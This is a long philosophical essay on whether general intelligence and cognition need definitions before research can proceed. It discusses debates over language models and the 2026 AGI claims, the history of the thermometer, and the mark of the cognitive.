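Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, used the look-up table against Chen and colleagues on Daily Nous. In principle, he wrote, a large enough table could handle any task that goes through a keyboard, but "no one would say such a system is in the least intelligent". Maudlin therefore thought that the informal definition of general intelligence fails, even as a criterion. When another commenter asked whether a machine that worked very differently from us could ever perform well enough to convince him, Maudlin said that output alone never could.

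Block was right about the definition. If a lookup table could do all the tasks and still not be intelligent, being intelligent is not the same as doing the tasks. But Chen and colleagues mostly use behaviour as evidence, and evidence doesn't have to rule out every possibility. Spilled ink could in principle dry into a readable shopping list, but it almost never does, so when we find a shopping list we conclude that somebody wrote it. Since nobody can build Block's machine, a long and sensible conversation could still be good evidence that a machine is doing more than looking up answers.

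A language model can't be a table of this kind either, because it is far too small to hold the conversations. It has to produce most of its replies in some other way, and Block's example doesn't show whether that way is intelligent. Maudlin answered that the size of the table doesn't matter. He said language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good output doesn't have to be larger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen disagree about.

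Block thought that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a conclusion Chen and colleagues could partly accept. If he was right, researchers who want to know whether a language model is intelligent should study its internal processing as well as its output.

### Wax fruit

Maudlin also argued that knowing how something was made should affect what we infer from its behaviour. He can usually tell at a glance that something in a grocery store was grown. If he knew that many people had spent a long time making things that look like fruit, and that the store might be selling some of them, a glance would no longer be enough.

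Some made-up numbers show how much difference this can make. Suppose that real fruit looks real 99% of the time and wax fruit looks real 90% of the time. In a normal store, where one item in a thousand is wax, an item that looks real has about a 99.9% chance of being real. In a store where half the items are wax, the chance is only about 52%, because wax is a much likelier explanation for the same appearance.

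Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, so a model might sound like an intelligent person because it imitates what such people write. Fluent conversation is therefore weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a stranger on a train. Maudlin said it would be stronger evidence in a silicon-based alien, which presumably evolved as we did. This weakens the comparison between language models and an alien on the radio, since people who would call the alien intelligent may be assuming a history that the models don't have.

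However, a suspicious shopper can bite the fruit. If only one wax apple in a thousand would pass this test, an apple that passes is almost certainly real, even in the store where half are wax. Knowing a system's origin should make us look for tests that an imitation would fail, but it doesn't justify ignoring the results when the system passes. Maudlin seems to ignore them when he says that no output could ever be enough.

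A hard mathematics problem tests a model's intelligence more directly than small talk does, provided that the model hasn't seen the solution, which can be difficult to check. A commenter on Leiter Reports quoted a paper from early 2026 about AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to the paper, several earlier solutions announced as new were already in the literature, and it was highly plausible that people had found the remaining ones years before without considering them important. Olympiad problems are a better test in this respect, because the organisers write new ones every year.

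### Two black boxes

In *AI and the human mind*, a short reply published in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objected that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes and compare only their outputs. He thinks the two are not comparable. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, and our concept of intelligence comes from humans. But engineers designed language models and know their working principle, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what the models do, without also attributing intelligence to them.

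He says that to show that a system is AGI, researchers would need evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. He does not say that AGI is impossible.

It is hard to see how any machine could meet this condition. Every machine works by some mechanism, and a complete understanding of that mechanism would account for everything the machine did. Vannacci's reasoning would also suggest that if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons, there would be no need to attribute intelligence to humans. Most of us would say instead that the neuroscientists had explained how intelligence works.

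"It predicts the next token" also explains little. It describes what the developers rewarded during much of the training, but not what the model does to make good predictions. Similarly, saying that a student passed her exam by writing down the answers the examiners wanted is true, but doesn't tell us whether she understood the subject. In Johnson's article, Leon Bergen says that he and other researchers "do not understand why we were successful" and lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci himself concedes that it is difficult to retrace how a model arrives at a particular output.

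His remark about where the concept comes from is a bigger problem for Chen and colleagues. If people learned the word "intelligence" from human examples, it might work like "gold" in Kripke and Putnam's theory, and apply only to things that share the underlying nature of the first samples. Maudlin also seems to think of intelligence this way. He says we begin with what we ourselves do, and attribute intelligence to others when we have good reason to think they do something appropriately similar.

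Chen and colleagues treat the word "intelligent" more like "clock". A sundial, a pendulum clock and a quartz watch have different mechanisms, but we count them all as timekeepers because of what they do. Both ways of using a word start from agreed examples, so two people could agree about every intelligent human and still extend the word to machines differently.

### Is the evidence comparable?

Chen and colleagues also have to show that the models perform as well as the people they are compared with. Critics most often mention the models' false statements and slow learning.

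Language models sometimes hallucinate, or state falsehoods confidently. Chen and colleagues reply that this is becoming rarer, and that humans also have false memories and assert them confidently. On Daily Nous, Elisa Freschi answered that models make quite different kinds of mistakes from people. Another commenter suggested testing this difference by checking how predictable the mistakes are. A philosophy professor can usually say where her knowledge is thin, and she probably makes the most mistakes there, but the commenter thought that a model's mistakes are completely unpredictable. If researchers found that models could predict their own errors as well as professors do, this objection would be much weaker.

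Chen and colleagues accept that children need far fewer examples than models do, but they compare this to two chess masters who now play equally well, although one took ten years to reach a level that the other reached in one. Freschi thinks the comparison fails because the difference in data is so large. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the AI researcher Joscha Bach also says a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet.

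The example of the two chess masters doesn't settle the question, because the faster learner is more intelligent at chess by Chollet's definition, even though both now play equally well. A supporter of that definition could therefore accept every result that Chen and colleagues cite and still reject their conclusion.

The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gave a more specific example on his blog, saying that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes decide for reasons of policy or politics that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on those opinions doesn't learn the real reasons. A commenter replied that this looked like ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. That seems at least partly right, since a clever foreigner who had read only the written opinions would make the same mistake. But Leiter thinks this still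 makes the models less intelligent than people who understand what courts are doing.

Chen and colleagues describe sceptics who retreat after each success, and always predict failure just beyond what machines have achieved, as dogmatic. This is fair to a critic who changes her test every time a machine passes it, but not to Maudlin, whose argument from the look-up table is 45 years old and never depended on how well machines performed.

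### Approaching the Bay Area

Competent speakers agree about clear cases, but in February 2026 they disagreed about language models. The first person to answer Leiter's question thought that models had reached human-level intelligence more than two years earlier. The next answered, "No, of course not." Leiter then asked for arguments. The respondents were mostly philosophers who knew roughly what the models could do, and they disagreed about as much after giving their arguments as before.

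Chen and colleagues could still be right, since people might disagree because some of them are biased. Belkin suggests that the subject upsets people because it challenges the idea that humans are uniquely intelligent. But if defending the claim that the models are intelligent requires arguing that some competent speakers are biased, the claim needs more support than agreement about Einstein and the calculator.

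In June 2026 the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to driving towards the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The destination becomes more ambiguous as the driver gets closer. A driver in Chicago needs no more precise destination than "the Bay Area", and passengers who would draw its borders differently still agree that she should go west. In Vacaville, an hour from San Francisco, they may disagree about whether they have already arrived. Regional planners include the town in the Bay Area, but some San Francisco residents wouldn't.

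The comparison explains why a loose idea of AGI served researchers well for decades and then started to cause trouble. When programs could play chess and nothing else, nobody needed to decide whether AGI included learning from experience or controlling a robot. Now people have to decide, because some machines have only some of the abilities they expected of AGI.

It also suggests that the ambiguity might shrink again. Everyone agrees that a driver in the middle of San Francisco is in the Bay Area. A commenter on Leiter Reports described a possible equivalent for AI, a machine that reliably handles every detail of every non-manual job and social interaction. Many people who now hesitate to call a machine intelligent would probably call that one intelligent.

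People disagree about when AGI arrived or will arrive. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it was already here. Agüera y Arcas tells Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He thinks the models became general when they acquired language because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things. The AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel, who calls the human level "an arbitrary point", said after using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it still lacked a creative spark.

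### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at a press briefing when the company released Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) repeats his words on that point from the *Washington Post*: "I do leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves". He added, "I think we're there."

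Other parts of the briefing were more cautious. The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reported that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, in the Swiss newspaper Blick, reports him as saying that AGI is not a clear threshold that can be measured mathematically. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI.

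Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but he told reporters that it had come in bits and pieces (Fortune, 2026). This counts against relying on recognition here. If people could simply see that a machine had general intelligence, a machine that clearly had it should have produced something like the moment he expected. Brockman saw that no such moment had occurred, and gave a personal opinion instead.

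Brockman gave some reasons for that opinion, which Blick summarises as a single system that solves hard scientific problems and also does ordinary office work, using the same software interfaces as people. These reasons are relevant, and Chen and colleagues could add them to their evidence. But Brockman didn't say how much of either would be enough. The newspaper complained that as long as AGI is a feeling, nobody can refute it.

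OpenAI's own definition didn't help readers much either, because journalists reported three versions of it. Business Standard quotes the company's charter, which refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Fortune says OpenAI once required a system to do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as humans, which is much harder. The Next Web says OpenAI means systems that are generally smarter than humans, with no mention of work. A reader who followed Brockman's suggestion and decided for herself could get different answers depending on which article she read.

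On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Free Press Journal, he cited how quickly OpenAI's models had improved over four years. He also said OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems and that another 400,000 Nvidia processors would come online. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* notes that he never defined AGI. Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

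Marcus was slightly unfair about the evidence, since rapid improvement is evidence of something. But it doesn't show that a system has reached any particular point, and the number of processors shows only how much computing OpenAI used. TechSpot (2026) reports that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year, and that in the first he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Making the announcement twice in one year suggests that he had no fixed idea of what would justify it. He also sells the hardware he was praising.

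Information Age reports that shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, and also said that it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

Chen and colleagues didn't define general intelligence exactly either, but unlike Huang's post, their argument has steps that readers can accept or reject. Someone who thinks that a history of imitation weakens the evidence, or that learning speed matters, can say which step she rejects and what would change her mind.

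Brockman also suggested that in a few years people will look back and say that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. He could be right even if no one ever finds a threshold. Similarly, passengers in the middle of San Francisco can agree that they entered the Bay Area some time in the past hour, even if they disagree about whether Vacaville is part of it.

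## Does research on the mind need a definition before it starts?

Many people who study minds or build AI say they can start without a definition of intelligence, just as Irving's driver can leave Chicago without knowing exactly where the Bay Area begins. They expect a good definition to come late in the research, if at all. Others think that researchers who can't say what they are looking for may spend years on the wrong thing.

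### Self-driving cars and charmed quarks

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* that a rough definition is enough to begin with. He was answering AI experts who declined to discuss human-level AI because nobody had defined it precisely. His example was the self-driving car. People had defined the term in various vague ways since the 1930s, and he asked which of these vehicles would qualify:

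- a car that follows a cable buried in the road;
- a modified 1955 Studebaker that braked for obstacles it detected with sound waves, but could turn only where somebody had programmed the turn;
- VaMoRs, a 1980s vehicle that steered by computer vision but wasn't ready for public roads;
- the cars that finished a 132-mile off-road race in 2005, given only the coordinates of the route;
- Google's car, which by 2013 had driven more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but struggled with snow and difficult merges.

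Engineers improved the cars without settling the question. Muehlhauser also cites mathematicians, who used the square root of −1 for about two hundred years before they worked out what it meant. They used it because it shortened their calculations and gave correct results.

But Muehlhauser notes that the engineers had precise measures to guide them, such as accident rates and how often a car got stuck. A car that gets stuck less often is plainly closer to driving itself. It was unclear how much each improvement would matter in the long run, and Muehlhauser says the same of progress towards AGI. AI researchers may still be worse off, since a champion chess program turned out to have no other abilities. Muehlhauser himself goes on to define intelligence in the same article. He adopts Legg and Hutter's definition, except that he divides an agent's ability by the resources it uses.

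John McCarthy, who named the field of AI in the 1950s, was more doubtful about definitions in a short note from 1983. He thought defining intelligence was not very fruitful, because AI researchers had to find a collection of mechanisms and analyse each one separately. His examples included searching through possible moves, matching patterns and learning from experience. Each program of the time had only a few of these mechanisms, and he was sure others were still undiscovered.

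McCarthy then tried to say what intelligence is anyway, and left readers to decide whether he had defined it. He described an intelligent entity as good at understanding what it observes about its situation and deciding what to do. He put words such as "understanding" and "goals" in quotation marks because he had not defined them either. He expected these concepts to be explained in terms of one another, and only the group as a whole to be connected to behaviour. He preferred this to an operational definition because the things we can test directly may not be the basic ones, and he pointed out that physicists don't offer an operational definition of the charmed quark.

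McCarthy's idea resembles Cronbach and Meehl's network of laws, but the comparison with physics makes it look more precise than it is. Physicists can leave "charmed quark" without an operational definition because the theory around it makes exact predictions. Theorists used the quark in 1970 to explain why certain decays are so rare, and in 1974 two laboratories found a new particle made of a charmed quark and its antiparticle. McCarthy's group of concepts made no predictions that definite. If a program drew silly conclusions from a story, his note would not help anyone decide whether the program had understood the story badly or not at all.

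### How temperature got its definition

Cronbach and Meehl used the thermometer to show how a measure can outgrow the judgments it started from. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history, which spans about 250 years, in much more detail in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

People first judged temperature by touch, which told them that one thing was hotter than another but not by how much. Around 1600 they started to build glass tubes in which the level of a liquid moved as the air inside warmed or cooled. The tubes mostly agreed with touch, but people soon used them to correct it. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has just been in cold water. The tube gives a single reading for the lukewarm water, so people concluded that touch was wrong.

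To mark a scale on a thermometer, makers needed something that was always the same temperature. They tried melting butter, the human body and deep cellars before they settled on freezing and boiling water. But the temperature of boiling water varies with air pressure, and water with little air dissolved in it can get several degrees hotter than usual before it boils. Investigators discovered these variations with thermometers whose scales relied on the boiling point. In the 1770s a Royal Society committee recommended using the steam above the water instead, because its temperature was steadier.

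The next problem looked circular. A thermometer maker who divides the tube between freezing and boiling into 100 equal parts assumes that the liquid expands evenly as it warms. To check this, she would already need to know the true temperature. The choice of liquid made a large difference. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read about 44 and one filled with water about 26.

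In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault got round this by asking the easier question of whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different types of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed well, even when he varied the density of the air. So he chose air thermometers, though he still had no definition of temperature.

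The definition of temperature came from theory. By 1854 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. This definition doesn't depend on mercury, air or any other substance. Thomson and James Joule then measured how real gases depart from ideal behaviour, and physicists could use the results to correct their air thermometers slightly. The theory itself rested on measurements made with the older instruments.

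Scientists also learned as they worked that they had been confusing temperature with heat. In about 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black realised that melting ice takes in a great deal of heat without getting any warmer, so how hot something is differs from how much heat it contains. Someone who insisted on a definition in 1700 might well have combined the two.

The history of the thermometer is the best case for starting without a definition, but people tell it knowing that the work succeeded. Phrenologists measured skulls carefully too, and no theory ever justified their measurements. Thermometer makers also had a definite requirement to meet at every stage, such as agreement with touch or with other thermometers of the same kind. Intelligence testers have met similar requirements fairly well, since different batteries of tests rank people similarly, but psychology does not yet have a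 theory that can define intelligence the way Thomson used thermodynamics to define temperature.

### What a team sets out to build

Wang agrees that research shouldn't wait for the whole field to accept a definition, and that physics and chemistry acquired their boundaries gradually. But he thinks each AI project needs its own working definition, because that definition determines what the team builds and what it counts as success. He contrasts this with a dictionary definition, which only describes how people use a word. In the dictionary sense, AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing. A journal can use that definition to decide which papers to consider, but a project can't use it as a goal.

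He sorts the working definitions of AI by what a machine is supposed to share with a person:

| What the machine shares with a person | What a team would build |
|---|---|
| Structure | A simulation of the brain |
| Behaviour | A program that passes for human, as in Turing's game |
| Capability | A program that solves hard problems by any method |
| Function | Separate programs for learning, planning, reasoning and so on |
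| Principle | A system that follows one general rule for making good decisions from its experience |

A program that solves a problem by trying every possibility would be a success for a team interested in capability and a failure for one that wants to simulate the brain. Wang doesn't share some people's hope that all these aims will lead to the same result. Even a perfect copy of a brain might not behave like a person, because human behaviour also depends on having a human body and human experiences. A team that pursues several of these aims at once will eventually face a design decision on which those aims conflict. Wang adds that a researcher who considers the discussion a waste of time still has a working definition, which other people can infer from what she builds and how she tests it.

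Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang defines "intelligence" but ignores "artificial", a word philosophers have argued about a good deal. Rapaport prefers to define AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable, where cognition includes belief, emotion, language, memory, perception and planning, among other things. Wang had complained that such definitions replace one vague word with others. Rapaport answers that making those words precise is part of the research, so each will become exact to the extent that AI succeeds. Scientists similarly changed their concept of the atom, which they had once thought indivisible, as they learned more.

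Wang also fears that researchers who work on memory, planning and vision separately will produce pieces that don't fit together. Rapaport accepts that the pieces must interact somehow, but says fragmentation has not seriously held back mathematics or physics.

Wang is right that a team has to choose an aim, but that aim doesn't have to be a definition of intelligence. A team could set out to build a program that learns a language from one grammar book, and work for years without deciding whether that takes intelligence. Rapaport's definition is a list that covers almost everything minds do, so it gives a team little help in deciding what to build first.

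### Bacteria and Otto's notebook

Researchers also disagree about what kinds of things can have the abilities on Rapaport's list. Cognitive science, the interdisciplinary study of the mind, began mainly with human abilities such as reasoning and language, but some of its researchers now study bacteria, plants and swarms of bees. Akagi (2017), in *Rethinking the problem of cognition*, traces the demand for an account of cognition to decades of such controversies, including one over whether the body or the environment can be part of a cognitive process.

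The bacteria show why this is hard to settle. *Salmonella* either tumbles about at random or swims steadily towards food. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland argued that a bacterium is too small to compare the amount of food at its two ends, and suggested that it compares the amount now with the amount a moment ago. To test this, they suddenly raised the concentration of food everywhere, so that no direction was better than any other. The tumbling bacteria began to swim steadily, each in whatever direction it had just been moving. They had evidently detected a change over time, which requires some trace of the past. Macnab and Koshland called this a "memory", in quotation marks, but by 2008 other biologists were writing about memory in bacteria without the quotation marks.

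Philosophers have had a similar argument about whether a notebook can be part of someone's mind. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address of a museum in a notebook he always carries. They also imagined Inga, who remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga.

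Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied in 2001 that cognitive science needs a "mark of the cognitive", a set of conditions that separates cognition from everything else. They wanted it to distinguish processes that are part of thinking from those that only help, as a lamp helps someone read. Their proposed mark requires representations whose meaning doesn't come from anyone's interpretation or convention. The words in Otto's notebook refer to a street only because English speakers use them that way, so the notebook doesn't meet this requirement.

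Facchin (2023), in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, describes Adams and Aizawa's fear that without a mark of the cognitive, or criterion for what counts as cognition, researchers would identify cognition by its results and then credit it to things that get the same results by other means. Aizawa (2017), in *Cognition and behavior*, also argues against treating cognition as a kind of behaviour. The risk is real, since visitors credited the horse Clever Hans with arithmetic when he was responding to his questioners' cues. But Pfungst discovered the mistake without a mark of the cognitive, by testing Hans with questioners who didn't know the answers.

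### Allen's fish

In *On (not) defining cognition*, Colin Allen (2017) thinks that cognitive scientists can do without a definition of cognition. He compares them with biologists, who have never agreed on a definition of life. Biologists study viruses with the same techniques they use on cells, whether or not viruses count as alive, and nobody proposes to study rocks that way.

Fish are another of his examples. Most are cold-blooded and lay eggs, but a few are warm-blooded and some bear live young. They don't form a complete branch of the family tree either, because some fish are more closely related to us than to other fish. As Carnap said, zoologists gained a lot by excluding whales, but the group that remains is still mixed, and specialists in fish don't worry about that. Experts on marine mammals similarly study porpoises and polar bears together because both have adapted to life at sea.

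In Allen's view, "cognition" is an umbrella term like these. Scientists build models of abilities such as memory, learning and decision-making, and a model may turn out to fit something unexpected. When a swarm of honeybees chooses a new nest site, for example, the supporters of each site inhibit the supporters of the others, and groups of neurons compete in much the same way. Someone who had restricted cognition to brains might never have looked for the resemblance. Allen also finds Adams and Aizawa's mark no clearer than the word it is meant to explain. He suspects that scientists don't use "representation" in the sense philosophers assume, and he says that the distinction between borrowed and original meaning is not an established one in the science.

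Allen considers the objection that people will just have the same argument about memory. He replies that this would be progress, because they could then ask whether the models that explain how Inga remembers also explain how Otto uses his notebook. This seems right, because psychologists know a lot about how memory behaves. Inga may recall the beginning of a list better than the middle, for instance, while Otto can read every line of his notebook equally well. The two cases could be alike in some respects and different in others, and researchers could report that without deciding where Otto's mind ends.

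### Facchin's two searches

Facchin takes the demand for a mark of the cognitive more seriously than Allen does. Such a mark would determine exactly which things are cognitive, which approaches are worth pursuing and which disciplines should receive a share of the funding. He argues that nobody can currently provide a mark that does all this.

Some philosophers look for the mark in their own intuitions. Facchin's first objection is that intuitions differ. In one study, Italian high-school students were much more willing than Japanese ones to attribute mental abilities to androids. In a Swiss survey, 44% of people thought robots are genuinely intelligent and 56% thought they are not. He also appeals to Rosch and Mervis and later psychologists, who hold that the things an everyday concept covers need not all share any one feature. Even if everyday thought did supply a definition, scientists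 might have little use for it. For example, most of us think of seeing as one process, but the evidence suggests at least two.

Other philosophers hope to get the mark from science. But cognitive science consists of rival traditions, and each implies a different mark. Some researchers take cognition to be the manipulation of symbols, others the activity of neural networks, and others the interaction of a body with its surroundings. Some traditions contradict each other, with one holding that cognition is largely independent of the environment and another that it essentially depends on it. Joining all the definitions with "or" would accept every tradition without settling which is right.

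More evidence may not help much, because the traditions disagree about what the evidence means. Both sides in the dispute over mental representations accept that brain states vary with things in the world and affect behaviour. One side says these states represent those things, and the other says they are just links in a chain of causes. Looking more closely at the brain won't show who is right. Researchers can disagree even within a tradition. Two groups who both see living things as constantly acting to confirm their own predictions have proposed incompatible marks of cognition, and only one of these marks applies to all or nearly all living things.

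Facchin allows that the traditions might merge one day, or that one might win. But anyone content to wait for that must believe that cognitive science will develop well enough without a mark, and then the main reasons for wanting one now disappear. This is his best argument, because it works even if he is wrong about how deep the divisions go.

He may well be wrong about that. Neural networks went from a minority approach in AI to the dominant one in about a decade because they worked, and nobody had to define cognition first. Their success doesn't tell us what happens in human brains, though.

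Facchin rejects the objection that he asks for too exact a definition. He says the demand for exactness comes from those who want the mark, and that a looser definition would be unclear in just the cases they want it to decide. He does not object to looser definitions that people adopt for other purposes.

### Does the argument carry over to intelligence?

Facchin's points about intuition apply almost unchanged to intelligence, and the Swiss survey was already about intelligence. But the mark of the cognitive is supposed to sort things into cognitive and non-cognitive, whereas people usually ask which of two things is more intelligent. A definition of intelligence, like one of height, therefore need not sort things into those that have it and those that don't.

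His argument from rival traditions is less convincing here. Researchers have proposed incompatible definitions. For example, AIXI is ideal by Legg and Hutter's definition, at least on its own reference machine, but doesn't qualify as intelligent under Wang's because it needs unlimited computing power. Yet Wang says that he isn't calling their definition wrong, and that his system and AIXI address fundamentally different problems. If so, the two definitions can coexist under different names. A lake contains more heat than a cup of boiling tea although the tea is hotter, and nobody has had to choose between heat and temperature since Black distinguished them. A system could likewise have a lot of one kind of intelligence and little of another.

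Some disagreements about intelligence are real contradictions. Anastasi and Jensen, for example, could not both be right about whether human intelligence is one ability or several. But they could study the same test scores, and each could say which patterns would count against the other's view. That is a better position than the one Facchin describes for mental representations.

His argument about waiting applies fully to research on intelligence. A psychologist who expects that research to sort itself out cannot also claim that it urgently needs a definition, though she might still need one for another purpose.

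### When a criterion can't wait

A researcher needs only a few examples and a hunch to decide what to study next. If she chooses badly, she loses some time, and colleagues with different hunches may do better. Macnab and Koshland didn't need to decide whether bacteria think before studying them. A funding agency has to be slightly more explicit, because applicants want to know whether they are eligible. But it can invite projects on decision-making in any organism, with or without a brain, and change the rule the following year.

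Comparing results requires more care. Muehlhauser describes Navlab, another of his examples, as fully autonomous for 98.2% of a drive across the United States in 1995, but the computer only steered, and the researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. A car that did all three by itself for 90% of the way might be better, but it would look worse to anyone who compared the percentages. To avoid this, the teams that built the two cars would have to state what they count as the car driving itself. They wouldn't have to decide whether the 1955 Studebaker was a self-driving car. For the same reason, AI companies that report scores on ARC-AGI-3 need to say which harness they used.

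Laws and contracts need a criterion fixed in advance, because the parties have a reason to disagree after a crash or a missed payment. In 2014 the engineering body SAE International published a six-level scale of driving automation. At level 2, the human must supervise constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions and the human must take over when alerted. An insurer can use that difference to help determine who was responsible for an accident. SAE now advises engineers to avoid the term "self-driving" because people use it in too many ways. OpenAI and Microsoft made a similar choice when they removed AGI from their contract and relied on dates instead.

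## When does a demand for rigour become a way to dismiss opponents?

An insurer who asks for a definition of "self-driving" needs it to settle a claim. In an academic argument, people sometimes ask for a definition, or accuse an opponent of conceptual confusion, because that is easier than examining the opponent's work. The two requests may be worded identically, so we can't judge from the wording alone whether a request is fair.

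### A debate at Tufts

In March 1978 the Society for Philosophy and Psychology held a panel discussion on AI at Tufts University. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked the field, and Roger Schank and Terry Winograd defended it. Schank was writing programs to understand ordinary language, in which people leave much unsaid. Someone who hears that John ordered lobster, paid and left the restaurant assumes that he ate the lobster. A program can't infer this without information about restaurants, so Schank tried to give his programs a large, untidy stock of everyday facts.

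Dennett recounts in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* that Chomsky and Fodor began by condemning Schank's project as a conceptual error, but their grounds gradually shifted. By the end, Chomsky had conceded that Schank might be right that people understand conversation by using hundreds or thousands of improvised mechanisms. He said this would be a shame, because psychology would then not be "interesting". He thought it would be interesting if it had a few deep laws, like physics, or if it had no laws at all, in which case he would rather read Jane Austen than Schank. Marvin Minsky answered that psychology could also be interesting if it turned out to be like engineering.

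If Schank's project had rested on a conceptual error, it could not have turned out to be right. When Chomsky allowed that it might, he gave up the original charge and was left with only his own taste, which a scientist is entitled to express but which is not evidence against a theory.

Dennett is a partisan source, however. He defends AI throughout the essay, which he wrote about ten years after the debate, and he tells the story to show that many philosophers simply dislike the idea of the mind as a gadget. Chomsky may have conceded only a possibility, without thinking it likely, as people often do in debate.

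Critics of such projects were sometimes right too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam doubted that anyone could write down everything a sophisticated person knows, and thought the resulting machine would probably be "dreadfully unimaginative". Dennett replied that Douglas Lenat was already attempting something very similar with a project called CYC, and that "we shall see". Lenat worked on CYC until he died in 2023, and it never acquired anything like a person's common sense. Winograd, who had defended AI at Tufts, criticised the field in a 1986 book, partly on philosophical grounds.

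Dennett admits that an argument made in advance can be a sound proof that something is impossible, but such a proof is hard to tell from a failure of imagination. He thinks philosophers respond with more argument, while AI researchers build the system and see what happens.

### Hegelian arguments

In his 2009 book *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientist Anthony Chemero gave a name to arguments that reject a research programme before its results are in. He called them Hegelian arguments, and defined them as arguments from little or no empirical evidence to the conclusion that some scientific approach will fail. The philosopher G. W. F. Hegel had proposed a series of numbers for the distances of the planets in 1801, and it left no room for a planet between Mars and Jupiter. Astronomers had found Ceres there a few months earlier. (Hegel was more tentative than the story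 usually makes him.)

Chemero imagines a cognitive scientist telling a colleague that somebody has already proved the colleague's approach hopeless. The colleague has read the paper with the supposed proof and doesn't believe it. Chemero thinks nearly everyone in the field is in the colleague's position, yet researchers find such arguments convincing only when they are about other people's approaches.

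*Philosophical arguments about methodology* (Liberman, 2014) quotes this scene and adds a real one. In 1966, when Liberman was seventeen, he heard the linguist Roman Jakobson give a talk, possibly about the metre of Serbo-Croatian folk epics. Fodor stood up and argued that Jakobson's school of linguistics amounted to a less rigorous version of a type of grammar that Chomsky had shown could not describe English, because of sentences with the word "respectively". He asked why Jakobson was still giving talks. Jakobson replied that this was perhaps not critical to the metre of folk epics, but that he was very interested in the ideas of a young man at MIT called Fodor, and asked whether the questioner knew him.

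Fodor was also too confident in the proof. In 1982 Geoffrey Pullum and Gerald Gazdar showed that the argument from "respectively" doesn't work, although Stuart Shieber later found a construction in Swiss German that does rule out grammars of that type.

Chemero regards Hegelian arguments as a sign of an immature science, whose researchers have no shared theory or agreed data to appeal to. Facchin offers some support for this by comparing how two arguments were received. John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding any Chinese, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many people who study the mind took this argument seriously. But Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini's largely conceptual case against explaining traits by natural selection met an extremely hostile reception.

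Even so, a claim can be sound without experimental evidence. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity in Legg and Hutter's equation, and the proof of this works because its terms are exact and mathematicians accept its assumptions. But an argument that a machine can never understand language usually depends on disputed assumptions.

People can also use the label "Hegelian" to dismiss an argument without examining it. The blog post *The "EC = Science, Anti-EC = a priori speculation" meme 4* (2010) complains that Chemero, whose own approach is embodied cognition (EC), accuses Chomsky of making a Hegelian argument against behaviourism but doesn't go through the evidence in Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures*. Chemero later agreed that everyone makes Hegelian arguments and said that those from his own side are just as bad.

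### John loves the girl

Chemero's hardest case is an argument he calls only "nearly" Hegelian. In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists modelled the mind with networks of simple units that pass signals to each other and learn by changing the strengths of their connections. Today's language models are much larger networks of this general kind. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that such networks could not replace the older theory that the mind works with symbols, as a computer program does.

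Fodor and Pylyshyn began by observing that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know only one of these sentences, but a native speaker never does. Likewise, nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity.

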